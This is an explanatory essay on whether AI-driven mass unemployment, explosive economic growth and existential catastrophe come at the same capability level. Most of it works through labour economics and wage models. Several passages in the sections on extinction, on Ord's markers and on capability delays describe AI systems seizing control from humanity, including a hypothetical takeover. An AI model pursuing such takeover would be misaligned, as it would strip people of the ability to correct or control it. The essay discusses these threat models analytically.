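# Whether mass labour displacement and transformative AI arrive at the same capability level

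## What are the three thresholds, and why ask whether they coincide?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could leave many people out of work long-term. It could also make the world economy grow at about ten times its recent rate, and it could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The capability threshold for each effect is the level of AI ability at which that effect becomes possible, even if it has not happened yet. People who study AI disagree about the order of the three thresholds and how far apart they are.

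Most people who talk casually about AI assume that job losses will come soon and that a growth explosion or the end of humanity will come much later, if at all. Some prominent experts share the concern about near-term economic effects. In July 2026, a group of economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, called for urgent preparation for the economic effects of far more powerful AI (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026).

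In *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, challenged the assumption that mass labour displacement would come before transformative AI. He argued that AI would have to outperform people at essentially every paid task to cause lasting unemployment, and that such AI might be close to doing everything scientists do. AI that can do science might even come first, because research requires less manual and social skill than many low-paid jobs.

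### AGI, PASTA and transformative AI

Part of the disagreement comes from the vocabulary. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all the tasks people can do or, in some definitions, all cognitive tasks. Only the first definition requires AGI to do physical work such as fixing a roof. One large survey asked AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which covers physical work and adds a condition about price. Some forecasters instead ask when AI could replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, which excludes physical work and allows 1% of remote jobs to remain.

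Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see the cloud clearly from the valley and sensibly plan for it, but as the mist thickens around them, they can no longer agree on whether they have entered the cloud. Ord thinks the mist has already begun, citing a February 2026 piece in *Nature* that argued existing systems count as AGI.

PASTA is Karnofsky's term, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". It means AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA is narrower than full AGI, since a system could run a research programme and still be bad at nursing or picking fruit.

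Transformative AI, by contrast, is usually defined by its effect. Karnofsky defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) distinguish it from AGI, which describes a technology rather than an outcome. They also doubt that any single indicator would mark a sharp boundary.

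Some definitions of transformative AI combine the technology with its outcome. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines it as algorithms that let machines do every economically valuable task better than people, and so would automate all human labour if firms used them. Mass unemployability and transformation then share a threshold by definition. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) instead proposes three levels, the lowest of which ("narrowly transformative") covers a practically irreversible change in one domain, such as warfare or education. AI could reach that level without displacing many workers. Two forecasters who both expect "transformative AI by 2035" may therefore expect very different outcomes.

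### Work

In 1930, John Maynard Keynes wrote of "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it (passage quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). This is a claim about relative speed and doesn't imply that the new uses run out. People who say that AI "takes jobs" may mean this, or something milder or much worse.

A hypothetical example shows how the possibilities differ. An insurer employs ten clerks, who spend half their time reading claim forms and half talking with customers. Then software becomes able to read the forms.

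- **A task that a machine can do.** Half of the clerks' work now falls in this class. So far nobody has lost anything.
- **A lost job.** If the number of claims stays the same, the insurer can dismiss five clerks. If cheaper processing brings in enough new customers, it may dismiss none.
- **A higher unemployment rate.** Should thousands of offices dismiss clerks in the same year, the rate goes up, and it comes down again as the clerks find other work.
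- **Permanently unemployable people.** The five clerks belong here only if no employer in any occupation will ever again offer them a wage worth accepting.

Each step needs more than the one before it, so figures for an early step are little guide to a late one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could significantly affect at least half the tasks in 19% of American jobs, and at least a tenth of the tasks in 80%. The estimate is about tasks rather than whole jobs, and affecting a task is weaker than automating it. The investor Vinod Khosla has proposed a stronger test, AI that can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. But as Brynjolfsson and colleagues observe, the set of tasks people do changes as machines take some over. Machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the work people did in 1800, yet most people who want work still have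 it, doing things that hardly anyone did then.

The unemployment rate is also an imperfect measure of a growing class of unemployable people, because it counts only people who lack a job and are looking for one. Those who give up looking drop out of the rate, so the growth of this class could show up mainly as a fall in the share of adults who work or seek work.

Durable unemployment means a lasting state in which many people cannot find work at a wage worth accepting. The definition includes wages because employers might still offer work, perhaps for less than it costs to live. This makes the threshold depend partly on policy, because a generous public income raises the lowest wage people will accept. The threshold also depends on how many people count as "many". Karnofsky gives the example of AI that can do everything that 10% of people can do. Others use half of humanity, which could require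 far more capable AI.

### Growth

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a long forecast of transformative AI for Open Philanthropy, gave the best-known numerical definition. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described AI that makes growth ten times faster, so that an economy that doubles about every 25 years would double every two and a half. Annual growth would rise from 2.8% to 32%.

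That is close to the other convention, 30% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines this as real gross world product in a year exceeding 130% of its maximum over all previous years. Using the previous maximum rightly excludes recoveries. If world output fell from 100 to 75 in a catastrophe and returned to 100 the year after, it would have grown by 33% but would not meet the definition.

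Economists also use a much lower threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI that raises total factor productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Where it has normally grown by 1% a year, growth of 3% to 5% would be enough, which is far below 30%.

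In theory, the reverse could also happen, with output growth rising while total factor productivity stands still. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, if machines substitute well enough for people, long-run growth can come from accumulating capital alone, without technological progress, because the stock of computers can grow much faster than the population. Output growth might then rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20% to 30% a year. So the two definitions measure different things, and neither is simply a stricter version of the other.

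The choice makes a large difference to future output. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several growth scenarios. The fastest follows Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, with world growth of 15% in 2027 and 30% a year from 2028. That would make the world economy about 9.4 times as large at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2026. The most cautious scenario adds 0.12 percentage points to a historical trend of 2.07% a year, which would make the economy about 1.2 times as large over the same period. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an "extreme change" case in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030, well beyond most economists' estimates. At an explosive growth rate of 30% a year, a gain of that size would take little more than a year.

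### Extinction and loss of control

An existential catastrophe from AI can take two forms, extinction and loss of control, which may require different abilities. Extinction means that everyone dies. Loss of control means that people permanently lose the ability to correct or replace the AI systems that determine what happens, though they might live on for a long time, even comfortably. An AI system could contribute to extinction by helping someone design a sufficiently lethal pathogen, even if it couldn't run a country. AI systems that had come to run armies, firms and ministries could permanently end human control without killing anybody.

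Either outcome could occur without first affecting the labour market or the growth statistics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, describes such a case in a remark quoted in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*: "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a different sequence, in which AI that substitutes for human researchers compresses decades of technological development into years or months, and AI takeover is one of several dangers that follow.

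This threshold is harder to locate than the other two. It depends on human defences as well as on AI, so better monitoring or better protection against pathogens would raise it. An AI system could also cross it without anyone noticing if the system never used the ability.

### Ord's three markers

In an essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, the Oxford philosopher Ord combines versions of all three thresholds in one definition. He places transformative AI at roughly the point where AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursued goals that people did not intend), or has made half of people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose that point because most plans for influencing the arrival of AI need to take effect before then.

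The first marker is a capability (AI *could* take over), while the other two are effects that have already happened (AI *has made* people unemployable and *has doubled* the rate of progress). Doubling the rate of technological progress is also much less than tenfold growth. For his own forecast, Ord kept only the takeover and technological progress markers, with a median date of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Elsewhere in the essay, he imagines double-digit unemployment by 2035 in a world still waiting for transformative AI. The two are compatible because a high unemployment rate falls far short of half of humanity being unemployable.

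An Effective Altruism Forum commenter on *Broad Timelines* objected that the three milestones differ significantly and that each is vague. The commenter argued that people might dispute for years whether AI could take over, and that it is unclear how "permanently unemployable" differs in practice from unemployed. One could add that "half" is ambiguous, since it could mean half of everyone alive, half of the world's workers or half of the adults in rich countries. Ord conceded that the markers "could come apart from each other" but saw no crisp definition that would serve his purpose, which is to estimate the date by which people must have solved alignment or paused AI development. He replied that asking about 99% of remote jobs would create another problem, because the answer might depend on a few jobs that the law reserves for humans.

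The defence is good for his purpose, because someone who needs a deadline can use whichever event comes first. But a forecast that one of the three will happen doesn't give their order. Anyone who wants to know whether mass unemployment will precede the larger dangers has to forecast each event separately, although the forecasts will be correlated because the same technical progress drives all three.

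### Capability plus delay

The difference between "could" and "has" also applies to each threshold by itself. Among the 14 common mistakes in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* is forecasting what AI "could" do instead of what it "will" do. A simple sum keeps the two apart:

*date of an effect = date of the capability + deployment delay*

The deployment delay is the time between when an AI system can do something and when it is widely used to do it. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe several sources of this delay. Physical experiments take time, regulators must give approval, and people have to adopt what the laboratories produce. Managers are also slow to reorganise work around abundant expert intelligence, so much of it is wasted at first.

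The delay between a capability and its effect can change which effect arrives first. Suppose that AI able to make half of all workers unemployable exists in 2030, but firms need ten years to build the robots, change the contracts and win over their customers, so mass unemployment would arrive in 2040. Suppose also that AI able to take control from humanity exists only in 2034, but does so within two years, by 2036, because it needs no customers. Mass unemployment would then come four years after the loss of control, even though the capability for it came four years earlier. The order flips whenever the earlier capability's delay exceeds the later one's by more than the gap between the capabilities. In this example, the delays differ by eight years and the capabilities are four years apart.

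The numbers are invented, and the sum is only a first approximation, because one effect can change the timing of another. A takeover in 2036 might prevent the mass unemployment of 2040. Faster technological progress could shorten every later delay, such as by producing better robots sooner. The delay before a takeover has no upper limit, because an AI system that could seize control may have goals that give it no reason to.

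In the example, an economist looking at employment figures in 2035 might see nothing unusual and conclude that AI was still far from being able to replace most workers, even though it had been able to do so for five years.

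## How capable must AI be to leave people durably without work?

Karnofsky's first example is truck drivers. If AI replaced all of them, more than three million Americans would lose their jobs, but he doesn't expect that many people to stay out of work, because truck drivers can do other jobs. When he wrote, automation had been eliminating occupations for centuries, yet American unemployment was 5–6%, roughly the same as fifty years earlier.

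The drivers would stay out of work for good only if machines outperformed them at essentially everything else too, and Karnofsky gives examples of work that might remain for them. Many patients want care from a human. Some manual work is too intricate for robots, which he thinks are improving more slowly than software. People could interview their neighbours to collect information that is otherwise hard to get, or produce training data for the cases where AI struggles. They might go back to farming, if richer customers want food from small, picturesque farms. These jobs could pay quite well, because automation elsewhere would leave more money to spend on work that still needs people.

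His condition for making low-skilled workers fully unemployable is therefore AI and robots that can do everything that, say, 10% of people can do. The figure is illustrative, and the standard is much higher than it sounds, because even people without any qualifications can follow a conversation, notice that a child is upset, fold a shirt and carry a tray upstairs. An AI system might write software better than any engineer and still be unable to do half of these things.

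But the argument requires enough open jobs for everyone who loses one, and a list of job types can't establish that. Training data looks like the weakest item on the list. In a CBS interview reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Could Triple Unemployment In Next Decade, Warns Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu*, the interviewer raised the example of Mercor, whose network of more than 100,000 freelancers helps train AI models. Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, replied that such jobs are few compared with the number of people AI will replace. If truck drivers took 100,000 of these jobs, only about one driver in thirty would have one, and Mercor's freelancers also include doctors and music producers. The argument therefore depends mostly on care and manual work.

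### Hot dogs, buns and farmers

*The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains the economics behind this kind of optimism using a toy economy with 30 units of labour. A hot dog takes two units to make and a bun takes one, so the economy produces ten hot dogs in ten buns. Then automation halves the labour needed to make a hot dog.

If people only ever wanted ten hot dogs, ten units of labour, or a third of the workforce, would now be idle. This assumes there is a fixed amount of work to share out, which economists call the "lump of labour fallacy". In the standard account, people want more hot dogs once they are cheaper, and every extra hot dog needs a bun. Five units of labour move from making hot dogs to making buns, and the economy settles at 15 hot dogs in 15 buns with everybody working.

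Yudkowsky argued that displaced workers did find other jobs in the past. Over four centuries, farmers went from 95% of the population to 2% in developed countries that grow their own food, and 93% of people did not end up unemployed.

Automating one task makes people more valuable in the tasks that go with it, as long as machines can't do those too. Horses had no such tasks left because machines could do everything a horse could do, and the value of a horse's work fell below the cost of keeping it. For the human case, Yudkowsky deferred to the economist Robin Hanson. In Hanson's model, machines at first complement workers and raise their wages, but then substitution takes over and wages fall as fast as computer prices. Yudkowsky guessed that this would probably never happen, because he expected AI to improve itself far beyond human level before moderately advanced systems had time to crowd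 people out of the economy.

He wrote when American jobs were slow to return after the 2008 recession, and he blamed obstacles to re-employment rather than automation. Possible obstacles included poor monetary policy, licensing rules and the high effective tax rates poor families face when they earn more. Germany had twice as many robots per person as the United States, yet its unemployment fell from 11% to 5% between 2006 and 2012 after labour market reforms. But he conceded that if people who lose their jobs still struggle to find new ones, automation that ought to make everyone richer could raise unemployment instead. So how capable AI must be to cause lasting unemployment also depends on how well an economy moves people into new jobs.

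One commenter on the essay thought Yudkowsky had not addressed the best opposing arguments. The commenter asked readers to imagine a willing, honest young man with an IQ of 70, who can lift and carry but can't read past a third-grade level, and to count the businesses on Main Street that would hire him. Some workers cost an employer more than they add even at a wage of zero, because a single mistake can be so expensive. Such people could become unemployable well before machines can do everything they can do, if the remaining work gets more complicated.

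The commenter also doubted that many truck drivers could find skilled work elsewhere in logistics, and rejected the comparison with earlier machines because steam engines replaced muscle, while computers are gradually taking over intelligence, which may be the last thing people have to sell. Steady technical progress also does not guarantee steady effects. Computers improved for decades before their benefits showed up in the productivity figures in the 1990s.

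Yudkowsky replied that the economy of 1920 found work for people like the young man, for example in laundries, and that people still do laundry, so something other than automation must have changed. This is a fair reply about 2013 but a weaker one about the future, because the commenter's point about complexity holds as long as future work demands more of people than past work did. The commenter's objection lowers Karnofsky's threshold for workers whom employers already hesitate to hire, but it doesn't show that the threshold is also lower for a capable truck driver.

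### Comparative advantage and the wage cap

Many economists would add that people could keep working even if machines became better at everything, because of comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they can do it at a lower opportunity cost than others, meaning they give up less valuable work to do it. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) gives the textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but hires the secretary anyway, because an hour of typing would take an hour away from making deals. Even a person who is worse than everyone else at every task always has a comparative advantage in something.

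A venture capitalist employs a secretary, even if he types faster, because his own time is limited. If he could hire copies of himself for a dollar an hour, he would have one of them do the typing instead of the secretary.

Suppose an AI system costs $1 an hour and works twice as fast as a person. Work that takes the person an hour takes the system half an hour and costs $0.50. An employer who cares only about the output will therefore pay a person no more than $0.50 an hour for that task. In general:

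*highest wage in a task = hourly price of the machine ÷ its speed relative to the person*

A robot that costs $4 an hour and works at half a person's speed caps the wage for the same task at $8 an hour. If no machine can do the task, there is no such cap, although competition from other workers can still keep pay low.

AI leaves a person durably unemployed only if machines cap her wage below the lowest she will accept in every task she can do. Suppose a warehouse worker won't work for less than $10 an hour. AI caps her wage at $0.50 for data entry and robots cap it at $8 for stacking shelves, but no machine yet caps it for elderly care, so she can become a carer if there are enough vacancies. If a care robot then arrives that works as fast as she does but costs $30 an hour, machines can do everything she can do, which is Karnofsky's condition, but she is still employable at a wage below $30.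 She becomes durably unemployed only once the robot's price falls below $10. The threshold therefore depends partly on cost, so AI could meet Karnofsky's condition years before it puts anyone permanently out of work.

Comparative advantage holds throughout this example, even at $0.50 an hour. It guarantees that trade between people and machines has some benefit, but Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that wages can still be too low to buy enough food. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that the principle does not determine how many jobs there will be or who will receive the gains.

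### Could scarce computing power protect wages?

Smith's case for high wages depends on computing power staying scarce. AI needs computing power and people don't, so the owners of scarce computing power will reserve it for the most valuable uses. Smith imagines a unit of computing power that could produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in a one-hour appointment, where a human doctor would produce $200. The same unit could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using it as a doctor would forgo $1,000 of value, so the human keeps the appointment despite producing a fifth as much value as the AI would.

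The wage cap gives the same answer. Engineering firms will pay up to $2,000 for the unit of computing power, and the AI doctor is five times as productive as the human one, so the cap on the human doctor's pay is $400. Her work is worth only $200, so the AI doesn't lower her wage. But if computing power became so plentiful that the unit cost $100, the cap would fall to $20.

Smith denies that abundance would have this effect. He argues that more AI makes society richer, and that a richer society bids up the price of AI's best uses. His argument holds only if demand for those uses grows as fast as the supply of computing power. Once the most valuable engineering jobs have all the AI they need, the next unit of computing power goes to something less valuable, and the price falls. Smith also argues that computing power will stay hard to produce, citing Rock's Law, under which the cost of a semiconductor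 factory doubles every four years. But a more expensive factory can still produce cheaper computing power, and Barnett notes that the world's supply of it routinely doubles every few years.

When he republished the essay in 2026, Smith stressed that he had called good jobs possible, not certain. They depend on a constraint that limits AI but not people. Energy and land don't qualify, because people need them too, and AI's owners could bid up their price until others couldn't afford food. He now sees his argument as a case for legal limits on the energy and land that data centres use. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to the original, rejects the argument more completely, arguing that comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that fail in a world with strong AI.

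Barnett wrote his essay for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. He assumes AGI that can replace people in all work, physical tasks included, and uses a standard production function:

*Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ*

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital such as factories and roads. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output:

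*wage = a · A · Lᵃ⁻¹ · Kᵇ*

AGI that can do any job counts as extra labour, and since *a* is less than 1, the wage falls as labour (L) rises. If *a* is 0.6, a tenfold increase in labour cuts the wage by about 60% if nothing else changes.

AGI could also help to build factories and speed up invention, and Barnett thinks it plausible that wages would hold up or rise for many years after firms adopt it widely. He is pessimistic about the long run because technology can't improve forever and land and energy are limited, so each additional worker, human or artificial, eventually adds less output. Human wages normally can't stay below subsistence, because workers would starve and labour would become scarce again. But they could stay below it if AGI costs less to run than a person costs to feed, because AGI would keep labour plentiful.

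Barnett put the chance of wages below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. So even though Barnett expects wages to collapse, he thinks AGI could exist for years before they do. In the formal wage models, which also cover partial automation, the timing depends on how quickly capital accumulates.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation would probably leave most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people also have income from other sources, such as investments. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automating work. People with few investments would need others to share that income with them.

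### When jobs disappear faster than people retrain

Everything so far concerns people who can never find work again. Karnofsky deals with temporary unemployment in a short aside. He sees no case that AI would cause anything importantly different from the job destruction and creation that go on all the time. This is the weakest step in his argument, because the amount of unemployment depends on how fast jobs disappear and how long people take to find new ones:

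*share of workers displaced and jobless = share of jobs lost per year × years to find new work*

In a hypothetical economy, 12% of workers lose their jobs each year and take four months to find another, so 4% are out of work at any time. If AI eliminates a further 5% of jobs each year, in occupations whose workers need two years to retrain, unemployment rises by 10 percentage points to 14%. To cause this, AI only has to keep taking over a modest share of jobs each year, which requires far less than being able to do everything that 10% of people can do. Unemployment stays high for as long as the job losses continue, even though every individual eventually finds work.

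Temporary displacement can also last for decades. In a reply that Yudkowsky added to his essay, the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that the machines of the Industrial Revolution came into use in the 1770s or 1780s, but British workers saw no big wage gains until the 1840s. A weaver who lost his trade in middle age would not have lived to see the recovery. Another commenter answered that steam power spread beyond a few industries only in the 1830s and 1840s, which would make the delay between widespread automation and higher wages much shorter.

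Another problem is that AI keeps learning while people retrain. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment says in Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* that AI may end up "chasing everyone who's chasing jobs". Suppose an accountant takes two years to become a paralegal, and AI learns paralegal work in 18 months. If the same thing happens each time she retrains, she never reaches a job before AI learns it, even though there are always jobs AI can't do. The economist Anton Korinek expects intelligent machines to learn any newly invented jobs faster than people can.

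Tao Lin, a safeguards researcher at Anthropic, described a similar sequence in an interview published in November 2026. He expects people to lose their current jobs, move briefly into new ones and then find almost nothing left to do, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns*. If he is right, temporary displacement is the early stage of permanent unemployability, and high unemployment could begin well before AI meets Karnofsky's condition.

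The sequence is least convincing for the jobs on Karnofsky's list. An accountant could become a carer without much retraining, and robots may be slow to take over care work. But she might not take the job at the pay on offer.

### Amodei's forecast and the economists' replies

The best-known forecast of mass unemployment at a capability level below transformative AI comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He described one possible future in which AI cures cancer, the economy grows by 10% a year, and 20% of people have no job. Growth in that future would be a third of the 30% a year that counts as explosive.

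The warning's two figures, the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs and unemployment of 10 to 20%, are hard to reconcile. If American unemployment starts at about 4% and nobody who loses a job finds another, about 6% of all jobs would have to disappear for unemployment to reach 10%. Losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs would be enough only if those jobs made up at least around 12% of employment. For unemployment to reach 20%, they would have to make up about a third. The upper end of the range therefore seems to require large losses among experienced or manual workers as well.

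*Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces how Amodei's position has changed since then. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low wages. Unlike his 2025 warning, this was a claim about durable unemployment. In May, he suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill the working day and makes people ten times as productive. In June, he said that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology, and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

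The May argument is the same as the hot dog story, and it depends on demand rising as much as output per worker. If each worker produces ten times as much and people want ten times as much, everyone keeps their job. If people want only four times as much, employers need only 40% of their current workers.

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, disagrees with Amodei about the near term. He wrote in July 2026 that AI had not materially raised American unemployment and that he didn't expect it to do so noticeably within a year. He explained that there is no occupation on the Labor Department's list in which Claude, Anthropic's model, handles every task. This is good evidence that few workers have become unemployable, but it does less to rule out displacement, because an employer can cut staff after automating half of their tasks. McCrory also reports weaker hiring of young people in occupations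 exposed to AI.

Other economists differ mainly about speed. Transformer contrasts Amodei's range with Goldman Sachs's forecast that unemployment will rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjust. In late 2024, Acemoglu estimated that AI would be ready to take over or heavily assist only about 5% of jobs within a decade. Even if all of those jobs disappeared, at a rate of 0.5% of all jobs a year, and people took two years to find new ones, unemployment would rise by one percentage point.

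In the later CBS interview, however, Acemoglu said that American unemployment could triple over the next decade in a worst case in which governments and firms do nothing. Tripling the June 2026 rate of 4.2% would bring it to almost 13%, which is within Amodei's range but over a longer period. Acemoglu was concerned about the speed of the change. He said that the first phase of the Industrial Revolution took about 80 years, while AI is changing many sectors at once in a year or two.

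### Lower pay instead of lost jobs

Automation can also hurt workers who stay employed. *Beyond Job Displacement*, by Autor and Thompson, compares two groups of American clerks who lost routine tasks to computers. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%.

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks were automated. Software did the accounting clerks' filing and simple arithmetic and left them the difficult problems, so fewer people could do the job and those who could earned more. Scanners and stock systems did the inventory clerks' tracking and pricing calculations, which had been the skilled part. The remaining work was mostly counting and stocking, which many more people could do. Across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, they found that wages rose by 18% when the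 expertise an occupation required went up by one standard deviation. They measured expertise by how specialised the vocabulary was in descriptions of the occupation's tasks.

This complicates Karnofsky's picture of the jobs that stay open. AI may make other jobs easier to enter, which would help people who lose skilled jobs find new ones, but more applicants mean lower pay. Care wages could fall even without care robots, because former office workers would compete for the vacancies. Karnofsky expects growing wealth to push pay up. In the most extreme of Anthropic's economic scenarios, employment shifts from cognitive occupations to all others, and cognitive wages end up 11.5% lower than without AI.

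Autor and Thompson also think that the amount of work is not fixed. About 60% of American employment in 2018 was in specialities that did not exist in 1940. But new work usually goes to people other than those who lost the old work, and Autor and Thompson are not sure it will appear fast enough. They are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will still work, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, and less certain about 2040 and 2050.

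They also think a country could reach a political crisis well before AI makes human labour obsolete. If workers' share of national income fell sharply within a decade or two, democracies might founder while most people still had jobs. Anthropic's extreme scenario includes such a fall. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* reports that in this scenario labour's share drops from 60% to 45% by 2030, with more than four in five knowledge workers still employed.

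## At what share of automated tasks do wages collapse?

Workers in rich countries earn good wages because labour is scarce. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, contrasts this with the centuries before the Industrial Revolution, when land was scarce and growing populations kept pushing wages down to subsistence. Machines and factories then multiplied much faster than the population, and the average return to labour rose to about 20 times subsistence. Korinek expects labour to stop being scarce once machines can substitute for it perfectly, because building machines would then have the same effect as adding workers.

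In Korinek and Suh's model (*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, 2024), wages can collapse before machines can do every task. The share of automated tasks at which wages collapse depends on how much capital the economy has.

### The threshold

Korinek and Suh divide work into tasks much smaller than those in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, making slides and reading students' expressions. In their model, the set of small tasks never changes. A new job such as prompt engineering only recombines old tasks, like writing an instruction, reading the result and deciding whether to try again, so new jobs don't create work that machines can't do.

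The model ranks tasks by complexity, which Korinek and Suh prefer to measure by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet takes hardly any. Walking over rough ground takes a lot, though people find it easy. Machines or people can do tasks below a certain level of complexity, called the frontier of automation, and only people can do the tasks above it. The frontier rises with computing power, and the automation share is the fraction of all tasks below it.

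Output requires every task. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and Suh set it below 1, so scarce tasks limit output. For example, a hospital that doubles its scans without hiring more nurses can't treat twice as many patients.

One unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one unit of labour. If the economy has K units of capital and L units of labour, and *s* is the automation share, firms spread the capital evenly over the automated tasks and the labour evenly over the rest:

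*capital per automated task = K ÷ s*

*labour per human task = L ÷ (1 − s)*

Take an economy with 10 units of capital and 1 unit of labour. When machines can do half of all tasks, each automated task gets 20 units of capital and each human task gets 2 units of labour. Human tasks are scarce, so a unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital. As the automation share rises, capital spreads more thinly and labour crowds into fewer tasks. Labour stops being scarce when the two amounts are equal, that is, when K ÷ s = L ÷ (1 − s). Solving for *s* gives the threshold:

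*threshold automation share = (K/L) ÷ (1 + K/L)*

In the example, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, and at that point every task gets 11 units of either capital or labour. The threshold equals K ÷ (K + L), which is the machines' share of the economy's total capacity for work. It is 50% if machines and people have equal capacity, and 99% if machines have a hundred times as much.

Automation affects wages in two opposite ways before this point. It raises output, because firms can use plentiful capital in place of scarce labour, and this makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But it also crowds workers into those tasks, which makes each worker there less valuable. While the share of automated tasks is low, the gain in output is the larger effect and wages rise. The crowding gets worse as human tasks run out, so wages eventually peak and fall.

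At the threshold, one more worker adds as much output as one more unit of capital, so the two earn the same. Past the threshold, some people do the same tasks as machines, and more automation changes neither wages nor output unless the economy builds more capital. The elasticity of substitution affects how far wages fall before the economy reaches the threshold, but not where the threshold lies.

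### A worked example

With A for productivity and σ for the elasticity of substitution, output up to the threshold is

*Y = A · [K^((σ−1)/σ) · s^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) · (1 − s)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))*

and the wage, which is what one more unit of labour adds to output, is

*w = A · [Y · (1 − s) ÷ (A · L)]^(1/σ)*

Korinek and Suh illustrate this with K = 10, L = 1 and σ = 0.2, which makes tasks very poor substitutes for each other. If A is 1 and machines can do 82% of tasks, the formulas give:

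*Y = [10⁻⁴ · 0.82⁵ + 0.18⁵]^(−1/4) ≈ 8.2*

*w = (8.16 · 0.18)⁵ ≈ 6.8*

The same calculation at other automation shares gives these results:

| Automation share | Output | Wage | Return on a unit of capital | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 0.07 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 0.13 | 84% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 0.35 | 63% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 0.94 | 14% |
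| 91% (10/11) | 11.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages peak when machines can do about 82% of tasks. As that share rises to about 91%, wages fall by 85%, while output rises by about a third. An observer could not foresee this fall from the trend in wages up to the point where machines can do 80% of tasks.

In this example, wages collapse without explosive growth. The example doesn't specify how long automation takes, but if the automated share of tasks rose from 82% to 91% over ten years, output would grow by about 3% a year, which is ordinary. Even if the rise took one year, growth would stop straight afterwards, because output stays at 11 until the economy builds more capital.

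The fall is less steep in Korinek and Suh's other example, which has equal amounts of capital and labour and an elasticity of 0.5. The threshold is then 50%, and by the same formulas (again with A = 1) the wage peaks at about 1.46 when machines can do 29% of tasks, then falls by 31% to 1. The fall is sharper in the first example because capital is plentiful and substitutability is poor. In both examples the wage ends up at A, which is what people would earn in the model if machines couldn't do any tasks.

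### A race between automation and investment

In reality, people save and firms build more machines, which raises the threshold. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. Their simulations start with capital K = 4.6, labour L = 1, an elasticity of 0.5 and machines already doing 61% of tasks. They chose the capital stock and the automation share so that workers receive 66% of income, because nobody has measured the share of tasks that machines do.

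With that much capital, the threshold is 82%. If the capital stock never grew, wages would fall with each further task automated, because they would already have peaked at 58%. If capital could adjust instantly, wages would rise until machines could do every task, then collapse all at once. Korinek and Suh prove that the real path lies between these extremes for a very wide range of saving behaviour. So if automation eventually covers every task, wages reach their floor when between 82% and 100% of tasks are automated, depending on how fast the economy invests.

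They simulated four scenarios. In "business as usual", 1% of the tasks that only people can do become automatable each year. There is no limit to how complex tasks can get, so some always remain for people. Output keeps growing by about 2% a year forever, and wages rise almost as fast.

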